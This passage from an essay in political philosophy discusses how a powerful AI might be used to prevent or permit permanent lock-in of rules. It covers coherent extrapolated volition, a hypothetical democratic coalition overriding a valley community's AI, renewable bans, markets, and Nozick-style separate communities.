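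Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. It also limits the AI to wishes that most people would share, such as not being turned into paperclips. The more narrowly the idea is used, the less the AI resembles Berlin's official. If an AI predicts that Fred will regret his choice and warns him, he can consider the warning and still take box A.

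### A coalition against permanent rules

All three proposals try to keep people from closing off the future too early, and some people will want to do so. Suppose five democracies jointly build the world's most powerful AI. They have no final society in mind, but they fear lock-in, so they agree that no group anywhere may adopt rules that later generations can't change. They give their AI the means to enforce this.

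If a general is building robots to rule his neighbors forever, stopping him is ordinary defense. The hard case is a religious community of 5,000 people who own a remote valley and threaten nobody. All the adults want an AI to run their farms, teach their children and preserve their way of life so that no later generation can change it. The coalition tells them to switch the system off and, when they refuse, sends machines to disable it.

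The best justification for overriding a community's choice is that its founders can consent only for themselves, while their choice also binds their descendants. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that liberals' reasons for valuing freedom also apply to people who don't exist yet. If 5,000 people found a community that stays the same size for 1,000 years, with a new generation every 25 years, their choice will bind about 200,000 people.

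This doesn't justify everything the coalition did. It supports making sure that anyone can leave, that children learn enough to choose, and that each generation can change the rules. The coalition could demand those things and let the community keep its AI for farming and everything else. Some members would still lose something they value, because a vow that binds their descendants means more to them than a custom anyone may drop. A value pluralist should admit that loss rather than tell them they are really freer.

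If the coalition wanted to go further, it could reason that the way of life the valley shuts out might have been the best possible future, that the best possible future has enormous value, and that preventing even a tiny chance of losing it therefore justifies any amount of force. This is the expected-value argument for the final society, with "the open future" substituted for "the final society". Rejecting premises 1 and 2 therefore hasn't protected the people in the valley. They need a limit on what the coalition may do to them, whatever it hopes to preserve.

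If nobody may ever repeal the coalition's ban, the ban is itself a permanent rule, and the coalition has adopted premise 7. If the ban must be renewed every 20 years, with a 95% chance of renewal each time, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting two centuries, and a single lapse might let someone lock in a tyranny. Yudkowsky faced a similar choice. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes might produce a bill of rights that lasted forever, "even if we change our minds later".

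A permanent ban carries its own risk of tyranny, because whoever controls the coalition's AI can stop everyone else. MacAskill told Robert Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that he favors distributing power widely, and that a group of democracies is safer than one because they are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of the five democracies had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least three would is just under 1%. The chances aren't independent, though, because the same war or persuasive AI could corrupt several governments at once, and the governments would be tempted to agree with one another against outsiders.

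The renewable ban is the better choice if the coalition can make a lapse less dangerous, for example by dividing control of the AI among its members and requiring long notice before the ban ends. People who think the ban is a mistake, including the community in the valley, could then campaign against it with some hope of winning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed a more thorough alternative, a viatopia "all the way down", in which society never finally decides how it should live. That would allow criticism to continue, but it would also never let people settle permanently on a way of life they want to keep.

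### Markets and separate communities

A different approach is to let nobody choose the direction. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, suggested that markets might be the best form of viatopia. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, tax companies for the harm they do to others, and otherwise let the future emerge from people's choices.

Ord replied that economic theory shows only that markets, under ideal conditions, reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, not that they maximize welfare. A world in which one person owns almost everything and eight billion are miserable can meet that standard, since helping the eight billion would take something from the owner. Markets can also reach a good outcome, but perhaps only after a huge redistribution of wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution matters and said that existing political institutions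 might be able to handle it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend a fuller version in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to approach the far future, and that longtermists who see only a narrow path to a good outcome underestimate how often liberal societies have survived predicted crises. In a conversation with Forethought, they said their "null hypothesis" is that today's liberal institutions may already have most of the answers.

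This is a sensible place to start, because people have tested these institutions and can still vote to change them. But past crises left governments dependent on workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can replace all three, as it could in an AI-enabled coup, voters may lose the power that made earlier governments respond to them. The fact that these institutions survived past crises is therefore weaker evidence that they would survive this one.

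The other possibility is many separate communities, as in Nozick's framework. MacAskill mentions his own idea of a "morally exploratory world", in which people move freely and the best societies win out over time, and the writer Scott Alexander's "Archipelago". Where people choose to move would be some evidence of which communities are good to live in. But a community can also grow because it has many children, seizes resources early or makes leaving difficult, and none of these shows that it is good.

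The valley could exist in such a world, alongside many others with different rules, and its people could keep living by their rule for as long as they wanted. Keeping the roads out of each valley open and preventing conquest would still take some force, as Nozick accepted, but much less than imposing one way of life on everyone.
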